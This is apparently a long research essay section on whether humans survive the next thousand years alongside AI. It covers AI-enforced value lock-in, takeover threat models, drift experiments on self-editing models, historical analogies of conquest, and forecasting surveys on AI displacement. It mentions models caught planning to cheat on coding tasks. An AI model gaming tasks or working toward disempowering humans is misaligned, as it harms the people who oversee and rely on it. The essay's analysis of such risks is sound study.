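### How much they claim

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that someone can align it well enough. They don't assume superintelligence, or that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived. The alignment problem they need solved is easier than the usual one, because a dominant institution could ban rival AIs and so could accept slow and expensive AIs of its own. Those AIs' values would also only have to be close to the founders'.

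They consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they can't rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that AIs would stay loyal. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

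The paper argues only that such an institution is feasible. It does not claim that anyone is likely to build one, and it says that some versions would be an existential catastrophe. It predicts that misaligned AIs would rule the world if alignment fails, but it leaves open whether that order would be stable. This is a major omission for anyone who hopes that humans could regain control after losing it.

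### What a permanent order would mean for people

An AI-run institution would be far harder to destroy than humanity is. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust they throw up can block the sun for years and kill crops. AIs could get through this on nuclear power or stored energy, and biological diseases would not affect them. So the institution could survive an event that killed every human. Its stability protects people only if it aims to protect them and is good at doing so.

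A locked-in order could leave humans in charge, keep them alive without any say, or begin after they were gone. Finnveden and colleagues count extinction as a lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of possible routes to lock-in, also includes an AI takeover that ends in extinction or lasting disempowerment. If, for example, a lasting order forms this century and the three outcomes have probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%, there is an 85% chance that humans exist and a 55% chance that they are in charge. As long as the order holds, those figures are the same for 3026 as for 2126, so a forecast for the next few decades is also a forecast for the next thousand years.

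If lock-in is possible but not certain, the long-run chance of survival is a weighted average of the chances with and without it. Suppose lock-in has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 85% chance of keeping humans alive throughout. Suppose also that without lock-in, humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then about 60%. Raising the 85% to 95% would add five percentage points, while halving the risk in a single later century would add only about one.

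### Links rot and companies change

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Tamay Besiroglu objected that digital information doesn't last long. Internet links, for example, soon stop working. Patel added their colleague Matthew Barnett's point that the spread of digital information has coincided with faster cultural change.

Link rot is good evidence about information that nobody maintains, like the five copies that nobody replaces, but weaker evidence about information that a powerful institution checks constantly. It does show that digital storage is not permanent by itself. The Library Innovation Lab calls permanence "a promise we keep renewing", so the difficult part is keeping an institution willing and able to make the repairs for a thousand years. Barnett's point is harder to dismiss, because people can preserve a text perfectly and stop caring about its content. Finnveden and colleagues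 rely on AI enforcement to prevent that.

Robin Hanson makes a broader version of this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson concludes that immortality is nowhere near enough to make values last.

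That is right about immortality alone. But companies and nations replace their members, and can't reset those members or consult an exact copy of their founders. Software stops working over time mostly because the systems around it change, and an old program will usually still run on an old machine. A locked-in order would therefore also have to slow change in the rest of society, which would take a great deal of power.

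### Competition among many powers

In the same interview, Ege Erdil objects that people who expect lock-in imagine one AI with a fixed goal. He thinks the future will probably contain many AIs that fail to coordinate and whose values drift, for instance because some stop working well in a new environment. He finds it weak to argue that a goal will be preserved forever because we could preserve it, and he points out that nothing like this has happened before.

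The lack of precedent is only moderate evidence against a permanent order, since no past ruler had AIs that could be copied. Competition is a more serious problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could resist rivals, but they assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Without that dominance, lock-in requires many parties to keep to an arrangement. If each of ten powers has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of overturning the order, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 37%, compared with 90% if only one power has that chance.

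In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky came to a similar view of his own earlier argument. He thinks technology could remove most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and the government's limited control over events. He is least sure about military competition between societies, which could disappear if one group gained a huge lead, if the great powers divided up space by agreement, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

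Karnofsky sees two possibilities if competition continues. Unpredictable change could go on, perhaps because people deliberately protected it, or the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings could predictably win and fill the galaxy. The second outcome would be almost as final as lock-in, although nobody would have chosen it, and humans would be unlikely to do well in it. So Erdil's objection makes a permanent order of someone's choosing less likely, but it doesn't make the long-run future safer for people.

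Karnofsky calls his discussion of lock-in underdeveloped. He says most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it, because the transition to a world that humans no longer run would still happen only once.

MacAskill says that several powers could also produce a lasting order. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, provided each could check the other's AIs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that a country could make an irrevocable commitment on its own, such as a promise to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if this harmed the country itself. That might deter attackers, but if nobody can cancel the promise after a false alarm, it becomes a permanent state risk, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a thousand years.

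Hanson doubts that any single power will become dominant, because he doubts that one AI will suddenly get far ahead of the rest. He also thinks that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition between values would be strong enough to freeze them, and might do so. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete central control of AI reproduction, which would need roughly this kind of authority. People who fear both selection among AIs and permanent tyranny therefore face a dilemma, and nobody has a convincing way out of it.

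### Whether learning systems keep their values

Researchers have begun to test for drift directly, though only over short periods. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behavior. Across 54 experiments, the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values also remained in one run of 101 rounds, although their wording changed. The experiments recorded the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The underlying trained model also stayed the same, so every round drew on the same original source of values.

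*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives some evidence against permanence. Coding agents with different starting values performed differently, but when they could edit those values in every round, the differences shrank roughly threefold, as the best performers got worse and the worst got better. This suggests that the starting values had less influence once the agents could edit them, though performance is an indirect measure of values.

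The most relevant test for a long-lived institution has one AI take over another's work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a simulation while messages pressed them to favor the environment instead. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. When they continued from the record of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had drifted, several adopted its drift, and some others seemed to recognize the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings.

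A record can also make a model persist with a goal that has been replaced. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal after 15 steps, and two of the models usually kept pursuing the old one. Both results support Finnveden and colleagues' preference for fresh copies that know as little as possible about their predecessors' work, and show why an institution can't simply let each AI carry on from the last. None of these experiments lasted more than about a hundred rounds, and all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish whether a carefully designed system would keep its values for centuries.

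### From possible to likely

Lock-in could be quite feasible and still unlikely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some group becomes dominant enough to attempt it, a 50% chance that the group then wants to, and an 80% chance that the attempt succeeds for a thousand years. The probability of lock-in by this route is then 20%. Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that an attempt would have a high chance of success, while Erdil and Hanson mostly argue against any group becoming dominant enough to make one.

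Some people may want to make an order permanent. Rulers have often tried to crush rival beliefs, and MacAskill expects that to continue. Even people who dislike the idea might want to lock in human rights, or to prevent a worse group from locking in something else. Finnveden and colleagues and Karnofsky also argue that a free society could enter a permanent order in any year, while a permanent order would rarely become free again. If the chance of entering one is 0.1% a year and nobody ever leaves, there is a 63% chance of being in one after a thousand years. The argument assumes that the yearly chance never falls close to zero, but keeping it that low for good would itself require some institution to last.

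A group could start with temporary control and repeatedly extend it. MacAskill imagines a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such terms would cover 1,270 years. If each term carried a 10% risk of losing power, the government would have a 48% chance of completing all seven. If the risk started at 10% and halved each term, the chance would be 81%. Like the time of perils hypothesis, the idea depends on how quickly the hazard falls.

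Lock-in might also happen without a dictator, a world government or anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. Values in the model can converge on a consensus that suits most groups badly, and the loop makes this harder to reverse. This is a mathematical possibility rather than an observed trend.

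MacAskill expects the events of this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Even if a future gets locked in, it may be nearly impossible to influence or predict today. Besiroglu accepts that change would slow at technological maturity, but he expects far more change before then than there has been since the 1500s. He doubts that someone in the 1500s could have done anything that predictably improved today's world, and he thinks people now are in a worse position.

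## Historical evidence: past survival and past displacement

No AI has ever governed a human society, so the past offers only indirect evidence about how people would fare under one. The record of humanity's survival is the longest and the easiest to quantify.

### What long survival rules out

Fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years, and perhaps 315,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this record to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of yet. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year, humans would have had about a one-in-500-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the real risk is almost certainly lower.

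How much lower depends on how much luck we assume. The table gives the yearly risks at which survival so far would have had a 10% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The figures in brackets are the resulting risks over the next thousand years.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk, if survival had a 10% chance | Yearly risk, if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
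| Modern humans, older dating | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (1.1%) | 1 in 14,000 (7%) |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.7%) | 1 in 23,000 (4%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.4%) | 1 in 43,000 (2%) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.7%) |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be well below them. Ord's estimate, about one in a million per year, is lower than every limit in the table. The longer records give tighter but less reliable limits. Using them means assuming that distant ancestors faced the same risk as people do now, and several species of *Homo* died out during the two million years in which the genus survived.

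Other evidence is consistent with the limits. The median species of hominin (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted somewhere between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Asteroids at least five kilometers wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, which would exceed most of the limits if each one threatened to kill everyone. But humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

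But only survivors can look back, so a long record of survival might reflect luck rather than safety. Suppose humans always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Then anyone able to date fossils would find that humans had survived for 200,000 years, however dangerous the world was, so the record would not be evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest, this happens by chance at a constant rate. If extinction usually came within a thousand years and science usually took a million, the few lucky species that developed science would typically do so after only about a thousand years, and they would find a short history behind them. A long history therefore still counts against a high risk. Even if science is as rare as it could possibly be, the likelihood of a record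 of $t$ years at a yearly risk of $\mu$ changes only from $e^{-\mu t}$ to

$$(1+\mu t)\,e^{-\mu t}.$$

For 200,000 years, this moves the 10% limit from one in 87,000 to about one in 51,000.

The bias is severe only in models where early science is almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find those models implausible because the timing of such steps has varied widely. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Their argument is reasonable, although the evidence comes from one species.

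These limits don't apply to the risk from AI, because the method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think newer dangers are probably much larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his estimate implies a risk of extinction that year more than four times the loosest limit in the table.

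Evidence from the past can occasionally put an upper limit on the risk from a new technology. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* examines whether a particle accelerator could trigger a disaster that destroys the Earth. Natural events such as cosmic ray collisions would trigger the same disasters at least a thousand times as often. The paper puts the natural rate below one per billion years, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. AI has no natural counterpart that could provide such a limit.

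### Gott's rule and the choice of a starting point

Some forecasts of how long something will last use only its current age. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, the astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed that he was not seeing it at a special moment. This implied a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, or between a third of its age and three times its age. It fell 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a critique of the rule that Gott later published.

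Something that has lasted $t$ years will last at least $T$ more only if the part of its life that is already over is no more than $t/(t+T)$ of the whole. If the observer arrives at a random point in that life, the probability of this is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+T}.$$

For another thousand years, $T$ is 1,000.

| What would last | Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
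| The human species | Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 99.5% |
| The nuclear age | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 years | 7.5% |
| AI research | Naming of the field, 1956 | 70 years | 6.5% |
| The age of chatbots | Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 0.4% |

The figures of 99.5% and 7.5% don't contradict each other, because the nuclear age could end without extinction if countries disarm or replace nuclear weapons with something else. If both figures were right, there would be at least a 92% chance that humans outlive the nuclear age. But someone who believed that only extinction could end the nuclear age would have to choose between 99.5% and 7.5% for human survival. That choice depends entirely on the starting point, and the rule provides no way to pick one.

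The estimate also depends on whether one counts years or births. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) applies similar reasoning to births. About 100 billion people have been born, and births are now so frequent that each year accounts for far more of humanity's expected total than a year did in the Stone Age. This gives an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year for the present century, or 18% over a hundred years. Gott's rule, counting in years from the origin of the species, gives 0.05% over the same hundred years. One standard reply to the birth version is that any given person is more likely to exist if a great many people will ever live, which cancels the pessimism.

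Gott's rule has passed some tests. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott checked it on the 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993. The rule gave each leader a 95% chance that their remaining time in power would be between 1/39 and 39 times the time they had already served. Of the 312 cases decided by 2003, 295 (94.6%) fell within those limits.

In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) accepts that the rule works for a group chosen without regard to age. In a large group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott refused, saying the rule applied to a random dog from the whole sample of 24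 dogs. Caves would have won all six bets.

Once the age is known, a forecast depends on earlier beliefs about how long such things last. If $\Pi(t)$ is the chance, as judged at the start, of lasting $t$ years, then the chance of lasting $T$ more is $\Pi(t+T)/\Pi(t)$. This matches Gott's rule at every age only if $\Pi(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$, which means a hazard rate of $1/t$. So the rule assumes that the hazard falls with age, which is what people disagree about. It puts the risk at 1.2% a year for the 81-year-old nuclear age and 0.0005% a year for a 200,000-year-old species.

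Caves would use the rule only when nobody can identify any relevant time scale, and thinks that watching how something develops is usually more informative. Gott also makes exceptions, such as for wedding guests, who are there because the marriage is beginning. People who ask how long humans will live alongside powerful AI are in much the same position, since they are asking because it has just started to arrive.

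### Animals, empires and an island

Age-based rules do not account for the type of danger. Comparisons with past displacement start from a large advantage in power that AI might share with earlier newcomers.

People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago. By about 10,000 years ago, roughly 70% of North America's genera of large mammals had disappeared, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. The climate was also changing, and researchers still argue about how much of the loss hunters caused. Hunters' role is clearer in the extinction of Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that grew to about eight meters. European explorers found it in 1741, and it was extinct by about 1768. Africa kept far more of its large mammals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt.

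More recent losses are often side effects of farming, logging and building. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. At the rate typical of the last two million years, only nine of the 29,400 species it evaluates would disappear in 150 years. Still, 543 is less than 2% of 29,400. Most vertebrate species have so far survived alongside humans, a much more powerful species, though many in far smaller numbers.

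Forecasters who worry about AI often cite the fate of other species, which shows that a newcomer can destroy others without hostility, just by using resources the others need. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) compares humans facing an AI that expands its activities with animals facing the growth of human industry. The paper adds that the newcomer need not be smarter in general, since a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself too fast for the immune system. But mammoths did not design humans, could not bargain with them and had no idea what was coming, whereas people can test AI systems, pass laws about them and decide not to build them.

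Humans are also harder to wipe out than mammoths. A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied how an AI might try to do it with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team still considered extinction possible, because a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone.

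Being numerous and spread out protects humans much less against a change to the whole planet. Critch and Krueger point out that all humans need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean and on Mars. Over a thousand years, AI systems that kept altering the Earth for their own purposes could drive humans extinct without attacking them.

The closest biological comparison is with other humans. Neanderthals made tools, used fire and lasted about 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably helped drive some other human species extinct. Gott's rule, applied just before modern humans arrived, would have given Neanderthals a 98% chance of lasting another 5,000 years.

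Human societies that met much stronger ones more often lost control than died out. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies did much of the fighting, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. By many estimates, central Mexico lost more than 80% of its people over the next century, mostly to disease. Spanish rule lasted 300 years, and the Aztec state was never restored. Millions of Mexicans still speak Indigenous languages.

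In the 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel used this case to argue that rivalry among AIs might not protect humans. Cortés had to break off his campaign to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, yet the conquest went ahead. The Spanish also relied heavily on local labor, for example in silver mining, so needing the local economy did not stop them from taking it over. But that need gave them a reason to keep people alive, and AIs might eventually have no such reason.

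The East India Company is a better comparison for AI that enters society through trade. It received its charter in 1600 and for about 150 years was mainly a trading company, often operating with the permission of Indian rulers. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and dominated most of the subcontinent by the mid-19th century with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. Someone in 1750 could have cited 150 years of trade as evidence that the Company was no threat to Indian rule.

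India became independent in 1947, 190 years after the Battle of Plassey, so a conquered people can regain control well within a thousand years. But Indians could master everything the British knew, and the British needed Indian labor and taxes. Humans might have neither advantage against AIs that think much faster than humans and run their own factories.

The Sentinelese have kept their independence for almost 170 years beside states that could easily have conquered them. Probably between 50 and 200 of them live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, and they drive visitors away with bows and arrows. The British founded a lasting colony elsewhere in the Andaman Islands in 1858. India has governed the islands since 1947 and forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel. By contrast, the neighboring Great Andamanese have fallen from several thousand when the colony began to about 50 today.

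Like humans under a dominant AI, the Sentinelese survive because others leave them alone. But their island covers only about 60 square kilometers and contains little that anyone else wants, while humans occupy the whole Earth. The Sentinelese also have no say in what happens beyond the reef. If India decided to build a port on the island, they could not stop it.

Erdil named Sentinel Island and Guatemala as places the United States could easily invade but doesn't. Patel answered that this is one reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare with AI, but that a much larger one includes the East India Company. Patel also mentioned the Opium Wars, in which China's settlement with Britain may have been better than more fighting but was worse than never having met the British.

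Erdil conceded that AIs could probably take over if they somehow coordinated to do it. But he gave more weight to how AI systems behave today, and found it hard to imagine them wanting to take over. Patel replied that models had been caught planning to cheat on coding tasks. Erdil compared those models to students who find the answer key printed on the back of the test.

The circumstances of past cases are more informative than a count of them, partly because people remember conquests better than the many times a strong country left a weak one alone. Strong groups have tended to hold back when the weak had little worth taking, and to keep people alive when they needed their labor. Humans now own nearly everything on Earth, so the beginning of a transition to AI looks more like Mexico or Bengal than like North Sentinel. If AIs later stop needing human labor, the sea cow, which humans hunted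 to extinction, becomes a more worrying comparison than either. Erdil's best point is that people are at least trying to train AI systems to be helpful, which nobody did with conquerors like Cortés.

### How long protection lasts

The rule that protects the Sentinelese dates from 1956. It would have to last longer than almost any state in history to protect them until 3026.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the lifetimes of premodern states with methods normally used to study deaths and mechanical failures. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then leveled off. The analysis covered 324 states, and the pattern held in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most around 300 years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable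 to collapse*, 2023). A second dataset of 291 states gave similar results (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

The danger to a young state grows as it ages, which is the opposite of what Gott's rule assumes. If the risk were constant, an average life of 200 years would mean a 0.5% risk each year and a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. The real chance for a typical state is probably lower, because older states face a higher risk than the average. A few states have nevertheless lasted for millennia.

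Size and power have not helped states survive much longer. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps nearly 700 large states from 3400 BCE onward. States became much larger after 500 BCE but did not last longer, and most of them, including the largest, survived for just a few centuries. The sample leaves out states that lasted less than 50 years, so it makes states look more durable than they were.

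The end of a state is not always a disaster for its people. CSER, the Cambridge research center behind the main dataset that Scheffer and colleagues used, warns that the dataset mixes true collapses with changes of ruling elite and simple losses of independence. A protected group's fate depends on whether the next regime keeps the protection. If regimes last 200 years on average, there will be about five changes of regime in a thousand years. If each new regime has an 80% chance of keeping the protection, the protection has a 33% chance of surviving all five changes. If each has a 95% chance, that figure rises to 77%.

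Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity and exploitative institutions may make states more fragile with age. Tim Lenton, one of the team, says some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that reinvents itself may drop its promises to people who can't enforce them.

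A few institutions have outlasted many states without keeping their power. Japan's imperial family has held the throne for at least 1,400 years, but for most of the period from 1192 to 1868, shoguns had the real power while the emperors kept their title and ceremonies. Humans who remained officially in charge of AI systems could end up in a similar position.

Premodern states did not have AI, which might help institutions last far longer, and they differed from modern states in many other ways. So 0.5% a year is at best a rough starting point for the risk that a protective regime ends. It is about seven times the 0.07% annual risk at which human owners would have an even chance of keeping their property for a thousand years.

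### Why the past gives no rate for AI

The evidence on natural extinction is good enough to use in a forecast. Natural hazards probably pose no more than about a 1% risk of human extinction over the next thousand years, so anyone who puts the chance of human survival to 3026 much below 99% must be worried mainly about human-made dangers.

Critch and Krueger mention Laplace's law of succession, which puts the chance of an event in the next period at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ periods without it. A hundred centuries without a natural extinction give about 1% for the next century, and Critch and Krueger call even this a naive estimate. Humans have no such record with AI, because they have not yet lived through one century with systems more capable than themselves. With $n=0$, the rule gives 50%, but it would give the same figure for anything untried, whether harmless or deadly.

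The history of displacement gives good reason to fear a large gap in power, even when the stronger side begins by trading peacefully. But it doesn't supply the missing rate either, because nobody has a complete list of encounters between unequal powers from which to calculate how often the weaker side survived. The cases above also differ from AI takeover because the weaker side didn't build the stronger one.

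## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters up to the year 3023

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a tournament of superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.1%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

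Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but neither group changed its forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions, so their records don't show which group to believe. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI, and others that the experts talked mostly to people who agreed with them.

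### Eight weeks of argument

To find out, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Since the organizers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

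The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important one, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

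The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The very strict definition covers only human extinction or a collapse of civilization that keeps annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It excludes a world in which AI rules over a billion miserable people.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the groups did not overlap. Little of this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would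 take over without everyone dying, which lowered the forecast but is hardly more optimistic.

### From 2100 to 3023

One participant suggested asking about more outcomes and later dates. The resulting survey covered six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction: people using AI to kill everyone, AI doing it intentionally, and AI doing it by accident. The fourth was the human population falling below half its 2023 level. The last two were life satisfaction in the median country falling below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale, either because people misused AI or because AI had that effect without anyone intending it. Bolivia, the median country at the time, scored about 5.7.

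| When at least one of the six happens | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The medians in a column need not add up to 100%, because each may come from a different person. The skeptics' medians add up to about 110%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the total risk from the bottom row, "never", and report 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. Adding the first three rows instead gives 40% and 39%, so the groups' estimates of the risk over the thousand years may not differ. However, at least three quarters of the concerned participants put the chance of "never" below the skeptics' median of 70%.

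These figures include outcomes that people could survive, such as a halving of the population or a century of misery, and exclude extinction from causes other than AI. They therefore don't directly give the chance of human survival. If no other cause kills everyone, the bottom row implies at least a 60% or 70% chance that humans will exist in 3023.

The groups agreed more because of the broader outcome than because of the longer horizon. This is fairly clear from a calculation using the medians, which the study itself doesn't make. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the skeptical group's. For any of the six bad outcomes by the same date, it is only 4.6 times as high. Extending the horizon to 3023 then lowers the ratio to 1.3.

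In percentage points, though, the gap grows from 20 to 27 with the broader outcome and shrinks, to 10, only with the longer horizon. The ratio is better for comparing how people see a small risk, but the difference in points matters more for estimating how much harm a policy could prevent.

The forecasts for particular outcomes by 2100 show what each side had in mind. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

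| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
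| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |

The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would live badly under AI. The concerned group thought extinction far more likely, but also gave nearly three times the probability to a world in which the median country is happier than any country was in 2023. The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" are slightly misleading, because the skeptics mostly doubted that AI would either make the world wonderful or wipe out humanity within 77 years.

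### A lasting risk and a passing one

A second calculation turns the forecasts into hazard rates. It divides the chance of a bad outcome in each period by the chance that none has happened before it, then spreads the result evenly over the years in that period.

| Period | Skeptics' implied risk per year | Concerned group's implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 0.10% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 0.14% | 0.05% |
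| 2200 to 3023 | 0.035% | 0.002% |

Between the first period and the last, the skeptics' hazard falls about threefold and the concerned group's almost three-hundredfold. The skeptics' forecasts look like a state risk that lasts as long as powerful AI exists, while the concerned group's look like a step risk, or a short time of perils, in which the outcome depends almost entirely on the next few decades.

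The skeptics are less worried than the concerned group about this century, but their forecasts imply more risk after 2200. If the world reaches 2200 without any of the six outcomes, the skeptics' medians imply a 25% chance of one by 3023, compared with 1.6% for the concerned group. If the last hazard in each column continued for another thousand years, the total risk by 4023 would be about 57% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

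That pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. With only eleven people in a group, replacing one or two could easily move the median. If the concerned group's figure for 2200 to 3023 had been 3% instead of 1%, the hazard would have fallen about ninetyfold rather than almost three-hundredfold. Someone who writes "1%" for eight centuries may also only mean that the risk is small. These are hazards for the first bad outcome, and because low well-being can be reversed, another might follow.

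### When AI takes over from humans

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never", which suggests that they thought displacement less likely than not.

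This 405-year gap is odd because the two groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100. The median was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. The typical skeptic therefore seems to expect at least 350 years to pass between AI being able to outthink people at nearly everything and AI being in charge.

The skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks might be the important ones and might need people for a long time, as with self-driving cars. They also noted that physical skills have generally been harder for machines than reasoning, and that power over the physical world may require both. They thought training data might run out, or that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely or might find it too expensive. Some expected people and AI to merge gradually, so that nobody could say which had displaced the other.

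Most of these reasons could explain a delay of decades, but they only weakly support one of three and a half centuries. That is longer than the time since the first practical steam engines, and the AI systems could work on robotics themselves. A deliberate decision to restrict AI is a better reason, but the restriction would have to last longer than the typical premodern state did, and the skeptics gave only about a one-in-five chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without being widely used. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap among the questions they have yet to answer.

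The question also covers very different futures. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether the question would include people deferring to AI advisers that truly served them, slowly turning themselves into AIs, or carefully choosing AI successors. Some participants did not regard displacement as bad.

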